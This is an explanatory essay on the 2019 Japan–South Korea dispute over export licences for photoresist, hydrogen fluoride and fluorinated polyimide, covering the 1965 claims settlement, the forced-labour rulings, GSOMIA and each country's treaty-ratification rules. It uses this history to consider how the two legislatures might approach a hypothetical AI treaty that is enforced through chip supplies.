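# Japan, South Korea and chip supplies since 2019: would each legislature wait for the other to ratify an AI treaty?

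## How Japan and South Korea depend on each other for chips, and how each approves treaties

Japan and South Korea are neighbouring democracies and US allies. Together their firms make most of the world's computer memory and many of the materials that go into it. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each contract to ship three chemicals to South Korea, whose chip and display makers relied on all three. Officials grant these licences only after checking the buyer and the intended use. Seoul complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and threatened to leave a pact for sharing military intelligence, and the two governments settled the dispute only in 2023.

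The quarrel bears on whether the Japanese Diet and the Korean National Assembly would each wait for the other to ratify a treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty exists, so any answer is an inference. If governments ever agreed one, they would probably want both countries in it, and both legislatures would probably have to vote on it. The answer depends partly on what each country can withhold from the other, and partly on who in each country has the power to commit it to a treaty.

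### Memory from Korea, materials from Japan

Japanese firms raised their share of the market for DRAM, the working memory of computers, from under 30% in 1978 to nearly 75% in 1986. They then cut output under a trade settlement with the United States, and Korean firms, with state support, met part of the demand. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), staff of the US International Trade Commission, describe this history in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*. By 2014, according to the paper, two Korean companies and one American company held more than 90% of the DRAM market. Japanese firms kept a strong position in the chemicals and machinery used to make chips. Three of the ten largest makers of chip-making equipment in 2018 were Japanese, and one of them, Tokyo Electron, had 15% of world sales, second to Applied Materials of the United States.

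South Korea still leads in memory chips, though by less than before. Samsung had 38% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix had 25%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), while the Chinese firm CXMT's share had risen from 4% to 10% in a year. The research firm TrendForce put the two Korean companies at 37.8% and 28.7% for the third quarter, according to Park (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

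The important product for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and place the stack beside the processor, so that data travels a short distance along many parallel connections. AI processors need this because they must fetch huge amounts of data from memory and would otherwise sit idle while waiting. South Korea's share of the HBM market is larger still. Counterpoint Research gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

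### What the three chemicals do

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in a process that can take more than 300 steps. To pattern each layer, workers coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and shine light on it through a mask that carries the design. The light changes the exposed resist, and a chemical bath washes away the unwanted areas, leaving the pattern of the circuit. The most advanced chips need a resist that works with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw much finer features.

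Replacing a photoresist is slow because, as Goodman and colleagues explain, a chipmaker and its supplier spend weeks or months refining samples, then several more months proving that the product stays consistent in full production. Stockpiling helps only a little, since the liquid keeps for three to six months. In 2019 The Japan Times reported that three Japanese firms, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, held about 90% of the EUV photoresist market. Goodman and colleagues found that Shin-Etsu did not advertise an EUV product, so the exact list is open to doubt, but both sources indicate that the suppliers were few and mostly Japanese.

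Hydrogen fluoride, as a gas or dissolved in water, strips layers from the wafer. Chemical firms also use it to make other gases for chip factories. Customers pay for purity, because a trace of arsenic or phosphorus can alter the silicon's electrical behaviour and ruin the chip. Japan makes less than 5% of the world's hydrogen fluoride, but its firms import crude product from China and purify it. Japanese press reports put their share of world output of the etching grade at about 70%. Hydrogen fluoride is also an ingredient of chemical weapons, which is why governments put it on export-control lists.

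Fluorinated polyimide is a tough, heat-resistant plastic. Electronics firms use it in printed circuits and above all in displays, where it can replace glass and let a screen bend. It therefore matters more to makers of phone screens than to makers of memory chips. Press reports put Japan's share of world production at about 90%, but Goodman and colleagues could not confirm this. These world shares do not measure how much Korea bought from Japan or how far it has since found other sellers.

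A treaty limiting AI would need something that inspectors can count, and chips are easier to count than computer code. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of specialised processors, those processors need HBM, and three companies make nearly all of it. Governments might therefore enforce a limit by licensing sales of processors, of memory, or of the materials and machines used to make both. This is an inference from the structure of the market, supported mainly by Goodman and colleagues' finding that few firms sell each input and that buyers cannot quickly replace them. If it is right, a treaty without South Korea would not cover most HBM, and a treaty without Japan would miss materials that the most advanced factories need. The reasoning gets weaker as new suppliers appear, and CXMT's growth suggests that they can appear quickly in ordinary memory. A duty to restrict chip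 exports would also be awkward for Japan and South Korea, because it would pass through the same kind of licensing office that started their 2019 quarrel.

### The colonial period and the 1965 settlement

Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and ruled it until 1945. During the Second World War, many Koreans did forced labor in Japanese mines and factories. The two states did not sign a treaty on basic relations until June 1965, when they also signed an agreement on claims. Diplomatic relations began that December, when the two governments exchanged ratifications.

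The *Agreement on the Settlement of Problems Concerning Property and Claims* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1965) required Japan to give South Korea $300 million in goods and services over ten years, and to lend it up to $200 million more at low interest. In return, both sides confirmed that the problem of property and claims between the two countries "and their nationals" was "settled completely and finally". Under minutes agreed at the same time ("The World and Japan" Database, 1965), no one could again raise the claims on a list that Korea had presented. Any dispute over the agreement was to go first to diplomats and then to a board of three arbitrators.

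Japanese governments have consistently held that this ended the claims of individuals, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty on Basic Relations between Japan and the Republic of Korea*, and the words "and their nationals" are the best evidence for their position. *The 1965 "Korea-Japan Claims Settlement Agreement" and Individuals' Claims Rights* (Park, 2001) examines the question under international law, where opponents of the Japanese position have two main arguments. The first is that a state can give up its own right to press its citizens' claims without extinguishing the citizens' rights. The second is that the agreement deals with property, claims and economic co-operation but never mentions colonial rule or compensation for it, so it might not cover a claim for wrongs done under an unlawful occupation.

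The treaty on basic relations left that second point unresolved. It declares the treaties by which Japan took over Korea "already null and void". The word "already" let Seoul maintain that they had never been valid and Tokyo that they had lapsed later.

Korean governments, civic groups and victims kept asking for restitution after the 1965 settlement, and a policy brief from Georgetown Law traces the 2019 trade dispute to those demands. Sceptics in both countries can cite the disagreement against any new treaty, though how much weight they would give it is a matter of inference. Members of the Diet can cite Tokyo's view that Korea reopened the settlement after taking the money, while members of the National Assembly can object that Japan uses it to turn victims away.

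### From signature to entry into force

A treaty usually passes through four stages. First, governments sign it to accept the text and show that they intend to join, but if the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind them. Second, the legislature votes to approve it, which allows the government to proceed. Third, the executive ratifies it, giving the state's formal consent. Fourth, it enters into force and starts to bind its parties once the conditions set in the treaty are met.

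A treaty between two countries can take effect as soon as they exchange ratification documents. Article IV of the 1965 claims agreement between Japan and South Korea provided for an exchange in Seoul and made the agreement binding that same day, so neither country could be bound before the other. The exchange took place on 18 December 1965.

A treaty among many states normally lacks that protection. Each government deposits its ratification document with the treaty's keeper when it chooses, and the treaty takes effect once enough states, or certain named states (called required parties), have done so. Unless Japan and South Korea are both required parties, one can be bound by the treaty's limits while the other is not, so a legislature might be tempted to wait.

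### The Diet's rules

Article 73 of Japan's constitution, in Japanese Law Translation's *The Constitution of Japan* (1946), gives the Cabinet the power to conclude treaties but obliges it to obtain the Diet's approval, beforehand or, "depending on circumstances", afterwards. In practice the Diet does not vote on every agreement. Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira set out the test in 1974, and Japan's government restated it in August 2026 in its reply to the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), a questionnaire on national practice. An agreement goes to the Diet in any of three cases:

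- Japan must pass a new law, amend an existing law or keep an existing law in place to carry it out.
- It imposes financial obligations beyond the budget.
- It is politically important, in that it sets the basic relations between countries, and for that reason requires ratification.

The Cabinet concludes everything else alone, as an "administrative agreement".

An AI treaty would very likely fall into the first group. Even if Japan's export law already gave the government the powers it needed, a treaty that obliged Japan to keep that law would still need a Diet vote. The Cabinet would have its Legislation Bureau check the text against Japanese law, then decide to sign, and then decide separately to submit the treaty to the Diet.

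The Diet has two chambers, and the lower one, the House of Representatives, has the final say on treaties. Each house decides by a majority of the members present. If the upper house, the House of Councillors, disagrees and a joint committee cannot settle the difference, or if the upper house takes no final decision within 30 days, not counting recesses, the lower house's decision becomes the Diet's. Article 60 sets this rule for the budget, and Article 61 extends it to treaties. On ordinary bills, Article 59 lets the lower house override the upper only with two-thirds of the members present.

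Under those two rules, a government with a bare majority in the lower house could win approval of an AI treaty against the upper house and still fail to pass the laws needed to carry it out. Japan's legislature might then wait for Korea by stalling the bill after the treaty has been approved.

### The National Assembly's rules

In South Korea, the President concludes and ratifies treaties under Article 73 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 1987). Article 60 gives the National Assembly the right to consent to certain kinds of treaty, including those that concern mutual security, important international organisations or trade, restrict sovereignty, place an important financial burden on the state or the people, or relate to "legislative matters". An AI treaty that included inspections or called for new laws would seem to fit more than one of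 these categories.

The executive, however, decides whether a treaty is on the list. *Domestic Procedure for Treaty Making*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea, assigns that decision to the Ministry of Government Legislation, which takes into account the opinion of the foreign ministry's legal bureau. The State Council, Korea's cabinet, then deliberates on the treaty and the President approves it. If the treaty needs consent, the government sends the Assembly a ratification bill. Assembly members have resented this arrangement. Their foreign affairs committee once proposed a law on treaty procedure to strengthen the Assembly's role, but the government objected to it as an "excessive restriction", Na reported in *The 'Treaty Ratification Consent Right' in a Difficult Position*.

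The Assembly has a single chamber. A majority of all members must attend, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. A tie counts as a rejection. The constitution has no equivalent of Japan's 30-day rule. Under Article 51, a pending bill survives the end of a session and lapses only when the members' four-year term ends. A majority that preferred to see what Tokyo did could therefore leave the bill in committee, without voting for any formal condition.

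Reluctance to ratify would probably show up at different stages in the two countries. Japan's lower house has the final say on both treaties and the choice of prime minister, so a Cabinet will seldom submit a treaty that the house would reject. Hesitation there is more likely to keep a treaty from reaching the Diet at all. South Korean voters elect the President and the National Assembly separately, so a President can face a hostile majority that delays a vote on the treaty.

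The treaty articles of the Japanese and South Korean constitutions set no deadline for ratifying a treaty after the legislature approves it, so either government could choose to wait for the other before ratifying. The articles neither provide for conditional approval nor forbid it.

### Export licences need no vote

None of these rules applied to the changes Japan made to its export controls in 2019, and the Diet did not have to vote on them. It had long before passed the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Law, which requires licences for controlled exports and leaves the details to the government. The trade ministry announced the change for the three chemicals in July. On 2 August the Cabinet amended an order under the same law to remove Korea from the "white list", now called Group A, of countries that enjoy Japan's lightest export procedures. Officials asked for public comments and, according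 to Goodman and colleagues, received 40,666, of which 95% were in favour.

Licensing is an executive power in Korea too. The constitution allows the President to issue decrees, and ministries to issue ordinances, on matters that an Act has delegated to them. In August 2019 the trade ministry was considering whether to drop Japan from Korea's own white list.

This limits what a legislator who fears a repeat of 2019 could gain by waiting for the other country to ratify the AI treaty. A vote there would show that the country accepted the treaty, but it would not stop the country's trade ministry from tightening export licences the following month, unless the treaty restricted how its parties may use them.

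## The court rulings of 2018 and Japan's licence changes of 2019

### The forced-labour judgments

On 30 October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court voted 11 to 2 to uphold an order for the company now called Nippon Steel to pay 100 million won (about $84,000) to each of four plaintiffs. They had worked in its predecessor's steel mills in Japan during the Second World War, under constant surveillance and without leave.

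Lee and Lee (2019), in *Yeo Woon Taek v. New Nippon Steel Corporation*, trace the case to 1997, when two of the plaintiffs sued in Japan. The Osaka courts accepted that they had done forced labour but dismissed their claim, and Japan's Supreme Court ended that suit in 2003. The two sued again in Seoul in 2005, with two others, and lost at trial and on appeal before the Korean Supreme Court revived the suit in 2012. It refused to recognise the Japanese judgment, which treated Japan's colonial rule as lawful.

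The majority held that the 1965 claims agreement, which had settled claims "completely and finally", did not bar the suit. It reasoned that the agreement dealt with debts and other civil claims, while the plaintiffs sought damages for what they had suffered under an unlawful occupation.

Tokyo relied on the negotiating record. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Background and Position of the Government of Japan*, Korean negotiators had asked before 1965 for compensation for the workers' psychological and physical pain, and the agreement then settled every claim on Korea's list. This is a serious point against the majority. Lee and Lee welcome the judgment but blame Seoul for accepting such broad wording. But they note that Japan's Supreme Court held in 2007, in a case about Chinese labourers, that a state's waiver of claims had not in substance extinguished the individual's right.

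Within hours, Foreign Minister Taro Kono said in *Regarding the Decision by the Supreme Court of the Republic of Korea* (Kono, 2018) that the decision "completely overthrows the legal foundation" of relations since 1965, and that Japan would examine "all possible options" unless Seoul acted at once. On 29 November the Korean court ruled against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in two more cases. Such suits have continued. In August 2026 the court finalised an order for Nippon Steel to pay 80 million won to another labourer's family, as Jiji Press reported in *S. Korea's Top Court Upholds Damages Ruling against Nippon Steel*.

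### The seizures, the fund and the missing arbitrators

The companies did not pay. Lawyers for the plaintiffs went to Nippon Steel's headquarters twice before the end of 2018 to ask for talks, without success. On 31 December they asked a Korean court to seize 2.34 million shares, worth about 11 billion won, that Nippon Steel held in a joint venture with the Korean steelmaker POSCO. The court agreed. The plaintiffs did not request a sale at first, but they had applied for one by May 2019, which meant Nippon Steel could lose the shares.

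On 9 January 2019 Japan asked for diplomatic talks under the 1965 agreement and, by its account, got no response for more than four months. On 20 May it requested arbitration, the next step in the agreement. Each government had 30 days to name an arbitrator. If either failed, each was to choose a third country, whose government would name one instead. South Korea neither named an arbitrator nor chose a third country. Its presidential office rejected the proposal on 16 July, and The Korea Times (2019) cited diplomatic sources who believed that Seoul had no duty to reply.

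The agreement's text favours Japan on that point because it says unresolved disputes "shall be referred" to arbitrators. But nobody had the power to appoint an arbitrator for a government that would not take part, so Japan could allege a breach and still have no tribunal to hear it. The failure of the 1965 procedure suggests that a Diet member who remembered it would probably want a stronger clause in an AI treaty, allowing a court or an official to appoint a missing arbitrator.

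On 19 June Seoul proposed that Japanese and Korean companies contribute voluntarily to a fund for the plaintiffs who had won their cases. If Tokyo accepted, Seoul would consider the talks Japan had requested in January. Japan rejected the plan the same day because, in its view, the plan did nothing to correct a breach of international law, as Shin reported in *Japan rejects Korean fund plan to compensate forced wartime labour* (2019).

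In July, with the export measures already in force, Seoul offered to add Korean government money for other victims, according to a ruling-party source quoted in Kim (2019), *Seoul proposes plan to compensate forced wartime laborers*. Japan's last deadline for arbitration passed on 18 July. The Nation's *South Korea's Foreign Ministry hits back at Japan's claim* reports that when the Korean ambassador mentioned Seoul's proposal the next day, Kono interrupted and called it "extremely rude" to raise a plan that Korea knew Japan would refuse.

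### What Japan changed in July and August

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced two measures on 1 July 2019, and press reports often treated them as one. The first took effect on 4 July. It required exporters to apply for an individual licence for each contract, instead of using bulk licences, to send fluorinated polyimide, photoresist or hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, or to transfer the technology for making them. The second was a proposal to take South Korea off the white list, and METI invited comments on it until 24 July.

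The clearest guide to the rules comes from the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a non-governmental body in Tokyo that specialises in export controls. It defended the measures from the start, and Japanese industry associations supported its submission to Seoul. Its papers are therefore better evidence of how the licences worked than of why the government changed them.

Bulk licences exist because Japan's controlled exports run to hundreds of thousands or even millions of transactions. Trade would stop if officials had to examine each one, as CISTEC explains in *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019). The exporter checks the buyer and the intended use under both bulk and individual licences, but under an individual licence METI then checks them again. Japan has three main kinds of bulk licence, and South Korea kept access to some of them for some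 goods.

| Bulk licence | Exporters that can hold it | The three chemicals, from 4 July 2019 | Other controlled goods, from 28 August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Firms with fairly simple internal checks, shipping to Group A countries | Not usable | Not usable |
| Special general | Firms with strict internal checks, shipping to members of the international export-control groups | Not usable | Usable |
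| Special | Firms with strict internal checks, shipping to regular customers | Not usable; METI reopened it for photoresist in December 2019 | Usable |

The Cabinet approved South Korea's removal from the white list on 2 August, published the order on 7 August and brought it into force on 28 August. METI also dropped the name "white list" and sorted all destinations into Groups A to D, as set out in its notice of the decision, *輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令が閣議決定されました* (METI, 2019). South Korea went into Group B, for countries that belong to the export-control groups and meet certain conditions, which left 26 countries in Group A. South Korea had been the only Asian country on the list, which it joined in 2004, and AFP (2019) reported that Japan had never removed a country before.

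After Japan removed South Korea from its white list, exporters could no longer use the general bulk licence for shipments there. This mattered most to smaller firms without elaborate compliance systems, since CISTEC expected large international companies to hold one of the stricter licences already. Catch-all controls also began to apply, so exporters needed a licence even for unlisted goods if they knew of a risk that the goods would be used to make weapons, or if METI told them to apply. CISTEC thought such cases would be rare.

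In August, METI added nothing to the three chemicals that already needed individual licences. South Korea kept easier terms than other Group B countries for many products, according to CISTEC's *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* (2019). Many Koreans had expected far worse, and CISTEC offers a plausible reason. Korean officials use their own white list to decide which destinations qualify for bulk licences, so exports to a country removed from it need individual licences for nearly everything. Koreans who wrongly assumed that Japan's list worked the same way would have concluded that Tokyo was about to review exports of thousands of products individually.

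### Which grades needed a licence

Nor did METI's order reach every grade of the three chemicals. Japan's control list follows lists that governments agree in informal groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. Both aim at materials with a plausible military use, so ordinary industrial grades often fall outside. EY's *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019) gives the main thresholds:

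- For photoresist, the main test was the wavelength of light for which the maker had designed it. The controls covered resists for EUV light and certain resists for wavelengths below 193 nanometres. They also covered some specialised products, such as resists for electron beams.
- Fluorinated polyimide needed a licence if it contained at least 10% combined fluorine by weight.
- Hydrogen fluoride needed one on its own, or in a mixture of which it made up more than 30% by weight.

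The changes affected the three materials very differently. According to CISTEC, the resists then used for mass-produced chips and the polyimide films in most phone screens needed no licence, and shipments continued as before. Almost all the hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers bought did need one, because of its high purity.

CISTEC put the controlled share of photoresist and polyimide at under 1%. The figure is evidence against the claim that Japan had cut off a whole industry, but it measures volume, which is a poor guide to importance here. Little EUV resist was used in 2019 because only a few factories, the most advanced ones, used EUV light yet.

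### One photoresist order, before and after 4 July

Suppose a Japanese company sells EUV photoresist to a Korean chipmaker under a one-year contract, with a delivery every month.

Before 4 July the company uses its bulk licence, which can last up to three years. It checks for itself that the customer will use the resist to make chips at the customer's Korean factory, and then ships. If the customer signs another contract in the spring, the company ships those orders under the same licence, without asking METI.

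After 4 July the company must first assemble a file containing the contract and a certificate in which the chipmaker promises not to put the resist to military use and to seek consent before passing it on. The file goes to METI's licensing division in Tokyo because the ministry has stopped accepting these applications at its regional offices (Baker McKenzie, *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures on exports*, 2019). Officials check whether the buyer tracks its stock, whether the delivery route makes sense, and whether anyone might divert or re-export the resist. If they have no concerns, they issue a licence, typically after 30 to 40 days.

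Each licence covers one contract, because the contract names the buyer and the goods that officials have examined. A licence normally lasts six months, though METI can match it to a longer contract. For this order, the company needs one licence, or perhaps two if METI keeps to six months, not twelve. Early reports that each batch would need its own licence were wrong, but each new contract requires a new application.

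The order would not have faced this obstacle if the chipmaker had wanted an uncontrolled grade of resist. If the chipmaker had meant to send some of the resist to a factory in China, the Japanese company would also have needed a licence naming China as the destination, whatever Korean officials allowed.

### Ninety days, and the first licences

AFP's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019), citing local media, reported a wait of around 90 days for every batch. Waits that long would have been hard to manage for a liquid that keeps for three to six months. CISTEC explained that 90 days was the standard processing period under Japan's law on administrative procedure, which exists to stop officials from delaying applications. It regarded 90 days as a maximum and said reviews usually took about 30 days.

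Others were less sure. In *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, a Japanese think tank paper defending the measures, Takayama estimated 40 to 50 days. In *Japan to tighten export restrictions to Korea*, the Tokyo trade lawyers Hashimoto and Morita expected about three months.

The licences that METI granted in 2019 partly support each estimate. It approved the first, for photoresist, on 8 August, slightly more than 30 days after the rule changed. It granted a licence for hydrogen fluoride on 29 August, about eight weeks after the exporter applied. Exporters of fluorinated polyimide did not apply until mid-September and had a licence by the end of the month. By 1 November METI had approved three applications for EUV photoresist and two for hydrogen fluoride gas, according to CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019). The gas applications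 took between 50 and 90 days, so approval sometimes took close to the maximum time.

Liquid hydrogen fluoride took longest. CISTEC listed no approval for it by 1 November and called METI's caution "unavoidable", given the worries about where earlier shipments had gone. Later that month, press reports indicated that METI had resumed licensing for all the items. A review could last longer than the official period partly because that period began only when the ministry had received a complete set of documents. Officials could therefore lengthen the wait without missing a deadline by repeatedly asking for more papers. No source shows that METI did this deliberately.

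METI eased one restriction in December 2019. After officials from the two countries discussed export controls in Tokyo on 16 December, it announced that exporters could again use the special bulk licence for photoresist. A supplier with strict internal checks and an established Korean customer therefore no longer had to apply for a separate licence for each contract. Hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide still required individual licences, and South Korea stayed in Group B until the 2023 settlement.

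### Security or retaliation?

Japan's official case for the licence changes began with the lapse of talks between senior officials from the two countries, who had met regularly until June 2016 to discuss each other's export controls. Japan told the WTO's General Council that it had simplified procedures for exports to South Korea in 2004 in the belief that Seoul would correct weaknesses in its system. It said it was returning to normal procedures after three years without a meeting (*ＷＴＯ一般理事会における日本政府ステートメント*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

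On 19 July METI added that South Korea's catch-all controls had a clear legal basis only for weapons of mass destruction, not for conventional arms. It also disputed Seoul's claim to have about 110 people working on export controls. By METI's count, only 11 reviewed civilian goods with military uses, and those 11 included staff who dealt with trade insurance and diamonds. These complaints were specific enough for outsiders to check, and by May 2020 Seoul had amended its law and added staff in response, according to 中島 (Nakajima), in *日本の対韓国輸出管理強化*, a study from a Japanese research institute. Tokyo did not lift the measures, saying it needed time to see whether the changes worked.

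The "inappropriate cases" are much harder to assess, because METI never described them. It said disclosure would expose individual companies' business and hinder enforcement. CISTEC went through public reports and suggested several incidents the ministry might have meant.

Korean chipmakers bought hydrogen fluoride from Japan and sent some of it on to China. Japan exported about 36,800 tonnes to South Korea in 2018, and South Korea sent about 4,000 tonnes to China, all of it to the two provinces where Korean companies had factories. If the export licences allowed use only in South Korea, these shipments broke their terms. They are not evidence that anyone made weapons, and CISTEC conceded that the Japanese exporters might not have understood the rules themselves.

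CISTEC also cited a list, which the Korean government had given to lawmakers, of 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods from South Korea since 2015. The goods included sodium fluoride, an ingredient of sarin, which went to Iran. The list is good evidence that some Korean firms broke the law, but also that the system caught offenders, since Korean officials had detected the cases. It does not establish that the goods came from Japan. A third report concerned a gap in trade statistics. South Korea had recorded 39,650 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride going back to Japan, which its government explained as the return of a defective product, while Japan had recorded only 120 kilograms arriving.

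Japanese exporters seem to have known no more than anyone else. In *「輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令案」に対する意見* (2019), the Japan Foreign Trade Council (日本貿易会), which represents trading companies, accepted South Korea's removal from the white list but asked METI to identify the goods, industries or companies that worried it, so that members could screen their sales better. If the main purpose was to stop dangerous diversions, it is odd that METI had not already told the firms best placed to stop them. METI's silence alone proves little, however, because secrecy is common in export control and, as Nakajima points out, Japan had no reason to show Seoul its evidence when a WTO case was likely.

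South Korea called the measures retaliation for the court rulings, and the best evidence for that view comes from Japanese ministers. In its announcement of 1 July, *大韓民国向け輸出管理の運用の見直しについて* (METI, 2019), METI first wrote that export control rested on international trust and that the ministries concerned had found trust between the two countries "significantly harmed". It then cited the inappropriate cases as an additional ground. The announcement did not mention forced labour, and a reader could take "trust" to mean trust between licensing officials.

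Two days later the trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, made that reading hard to accept. In tweets that Nakajima reproduces, Seko first set out the complaints about Korean export controls. He then wrote that South Korea had offered no satisfactory solution on the wartime labourers before the G20 summit in Osaka, and that the ministries had concluded from this and other unfriendly acts that trust had broken down. The same day, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied mixing history with trade, but Associated Press (2019) quoted him as saying of a country that breaks its promises that "we cannot give it preferential treatment like before". Japan nevertheless told the WTO later that month that the measures had nothing to do with forced labour.

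Some critics in Japan blamed Seko's poor grasp of export control for the tweets. Nakajima disagrees and points instead to the upper house election on 21 July. A newspaper reported that leaders of the governing Liberal Democratic Party were advising candidates to mention the controls in their speeches. The measures were popular, with support from 58% of respondents in a July poll and 67% around the end of August, including 60% of those who did not support the Cabinet. According to the Heritage Foundation (2019), a senior official in Japan's foreign ministry said that Korea's refusal of arbitration could lead Japan to take "responsive measures", but the official may not have meant export controls.

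Abe later said that the controls were a response to a Korean government that had offered no solution after the rulings. He said this in interviews that began in October 2020, after he left office, and were published as a memoir in 2023. According to Asia Economy's *Publication of Former Japanese Prime Minister Abe's Memoir*, he added that "the two issues were linked" so that Seoul would take the labour problem more seriously. He still maintained that tighter procedures were not restrictions and broke no trade rule. But his account comes close to settling the question of motive, because he led the government and had no obvious reason to invent a link that his own ministers had denied.

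The main argument on the other side is that the measures were mild. METI kept the stricter bulk licences open for most goods, added no further chemicals to its list and approved applications when it found no concern. A government that wanted to damage South Korea's chip industry could have done far more. But Abe described an attempt to get Seoul's attention, and a limited measure that might be followed by others would serve that purpose well, so the approvals are consistent with both explanations.

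Japan probably had real complaints about Korean export controls and acted on them in July 2019 because of the forced-labour dispute. The complaints about lapsed talks were three years old by then, while the fund proposal had failed less than two weeks before. This has probably left each legislature with a different suspicion, though this is an inference. Members of South Korea's National Assembly have reason to fear that Tokyo would use a licensing power under an AI treaty to win an unrelated dispute. Members of Japan's Diet who accept their government's account of the 1965 agreement have reason to doubt that a Korean ratification would hold if a Korean court later read the treaty differently. Waiting for Seoul to ratify first would do little to remove that doubt, because South Korea also ratified the 1965 agreement.

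## Korea's response: the intelligence pact and the WTO complaint, 2019–2022

South Korea's National Assembly responded to Japan's measures by passing a resolution and a budget, and later by changing the law. President Moon Jae-in's government removed Japan from Korea's own list of preferred trading partners, gave notice to end an intelligence agreement and complained to the WTO, all without an Assembly vote.

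### The National Assembly's resolution

The Assembly condemned the export curbs in two stages. Its Foreign Affairs and Unification Committee adopted a resolution on 22 July 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Urging Japan's withdrawal of trade restrictions* (2019). No one objected. The resolution accused Japan of harming friendly relations and disturbing free and fair trade, and promised a strong response from Seoul, according to a news broadcast on Dailymotion. Nine members planned to present it to their Japanese counterparts in Tokyo at the end of the month, Park (2019) reported in *Lawmakers of South Korea, Japan to meet next week*.

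The full Assembly followed on 2 August, the day Japan's Cabinet decided to take South Korea off the white list. Its vote was also unanimous, according to Kim's *National Assembly Speaker expresses deep regret over Japan's whitelist decision*. The same day, members approved an extra budget of 5.83 trillion won by 196 votes to 12, with 20 abstentions, The Korea Post reported. Of that, 273.2 billion won was for developing materials, parts and equipment, according to the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul.

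The budget had taken 99 days to pass because the parties were deadlocked, but nobody voted against the resolution on Japan, which is some evidence that the Assembly can unite quickly against Tokyo. However, the resolution was not binding, and the parties disagreed about what should follow. The conservative opposition condemned Japan's decision and asked both governments to find a diplomatic solution. The governing Democratic Party suggested that Korea might end the intelligence agreement.

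### Korea's own list, and the boycott

Seoul postponed a decision on its own white list on 8 August, the day Japan approved the first shipment of photoresist. On 12 August it decided to remove Japan, one of 29 countries on the list. The trade minister, Sung Yun-mo, said that Japan had failed to uphold international principles in its export controls, according to MPR News' *South Korea to remove Japan from preferred trade list* (2019). Moon said the same day that his government would avoid "emotional" reactions.

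Korea's change took effect on 18 September. On paper it was harsher than Japan's, because it generally required individual licences for controlled goods, not just for three chemicals. CISTEC, the Japanese export-control body, accused Seoul of a double standard, arguing that if individual licences for three chemicals broke WTO rules, Korea's change broke them on a larger scale.

Korean consumers had meanwhile begun to boycott Japanese products and holidays in Japan. In late July a Korean credit-card company reported that card spending at the Japanese retailer Muji had fallen by a third. Sales at the clothing chain Uniqlo fell by about 40%, and it announced it would close a store in central Seoul. Neither government controlled the boycott, but it made backing down early riskier for Korean politicians.

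### The intelligence agreement

The General Security of Military Information Agreement, or GSOMIA, lets Japan and South Korea share classified military information directly. The two governments signed it in November 2016, mainly to pool what they knew about North Korea's weapons. It renews automatically each year unless one side gives 90 days' written notice.

GSOMIA, the intelligence pact, has nothing to do with trade, but the Democratic Party connected the two through the word "trust", which Japan's trade ministry, METI, had used to justify its licence changes. On 2 August the party asked why South Korea should trust Japan with military secrets if Japan classed South Korea as a country it could not trust.

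On 22 August, two days before that year's deadline for notice, Moon's office announced that South Korea would end GSOMIA. It said that Japan had gravely changed the conditions for security cooperation by removing South Korea from the white list. The agreement would lapse at midnight on 22 November.

The argument had some logic, since a state that doubts a neighbour's handling of sensitive chemicals might also doubt its handling of secrets. But Korea would have lost intelligence by ending the agreement, and North Korea had fired several short-range weapons in the weeks before the announcement. The decision makes more sense as a way to press Tokyo, and also Washington, which wanted its two allies to work together. The 90 days gave all three governments time to bargain.

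The United States put most of its public pressure on Seoul. The Pentagon expressed concern and disappointment at the notice, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged Korea to keep the agreement when he visited in mid-November. A text in the Congressional Record (2019) for 24 September called for deeper diplomatic and security cooperation among the three countries.

On 22 November, hours before GSOMIA was due to lapse, Seoul suspended the effect of its notice. It also halted its WTO complaint while the two governments discussed export controls. Korea reserved the right to let the agreement end at any time, and GSOMIA stayed in force on those terms until the 2023 settlement.

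In return, Korea got talks on export controls. According to METI's list of announcements, senior officials held a formal dialogue in December 2019, the first since 2016, and another in March 2020. Four days after the December meeting, Japan again allowed one type of bulk licence for photoresist. It is hard to know how much Korea's threat contributed to this. Japan had complained from the start about the lack of such talks, so agreeing to them was a small concession, and it kept its other restrictions.

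The Assembly did not vote on the notice or its suspension, or on GSOMIA itself in 2016, when an earlier government concluded the agreement without seeking its consent. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a president would treat a treaty the Assembly had approved, which might be politically harder to leave. But it shows that a Korean government was willing to risk a security agreement in a dispute over chip supplies. A member of Japan's Diet could reasonably infer that Seoul might do the same with an AI treaty, even if the Assembly had approved it.

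### The complaint of September 2019

On 28 August, the day South Korea's removal from the white list took effect, Prime Minister Lee Nak-yon promised to go to the WTO, according to Reuters' *South Korea's Prime Minister expresses regret over Japan's 'white list' removal* (2019). Seoul filed the complaint, DS590, on 11 September. It challenged only the individual licences for the three chemicals and the related technology, not the white list.

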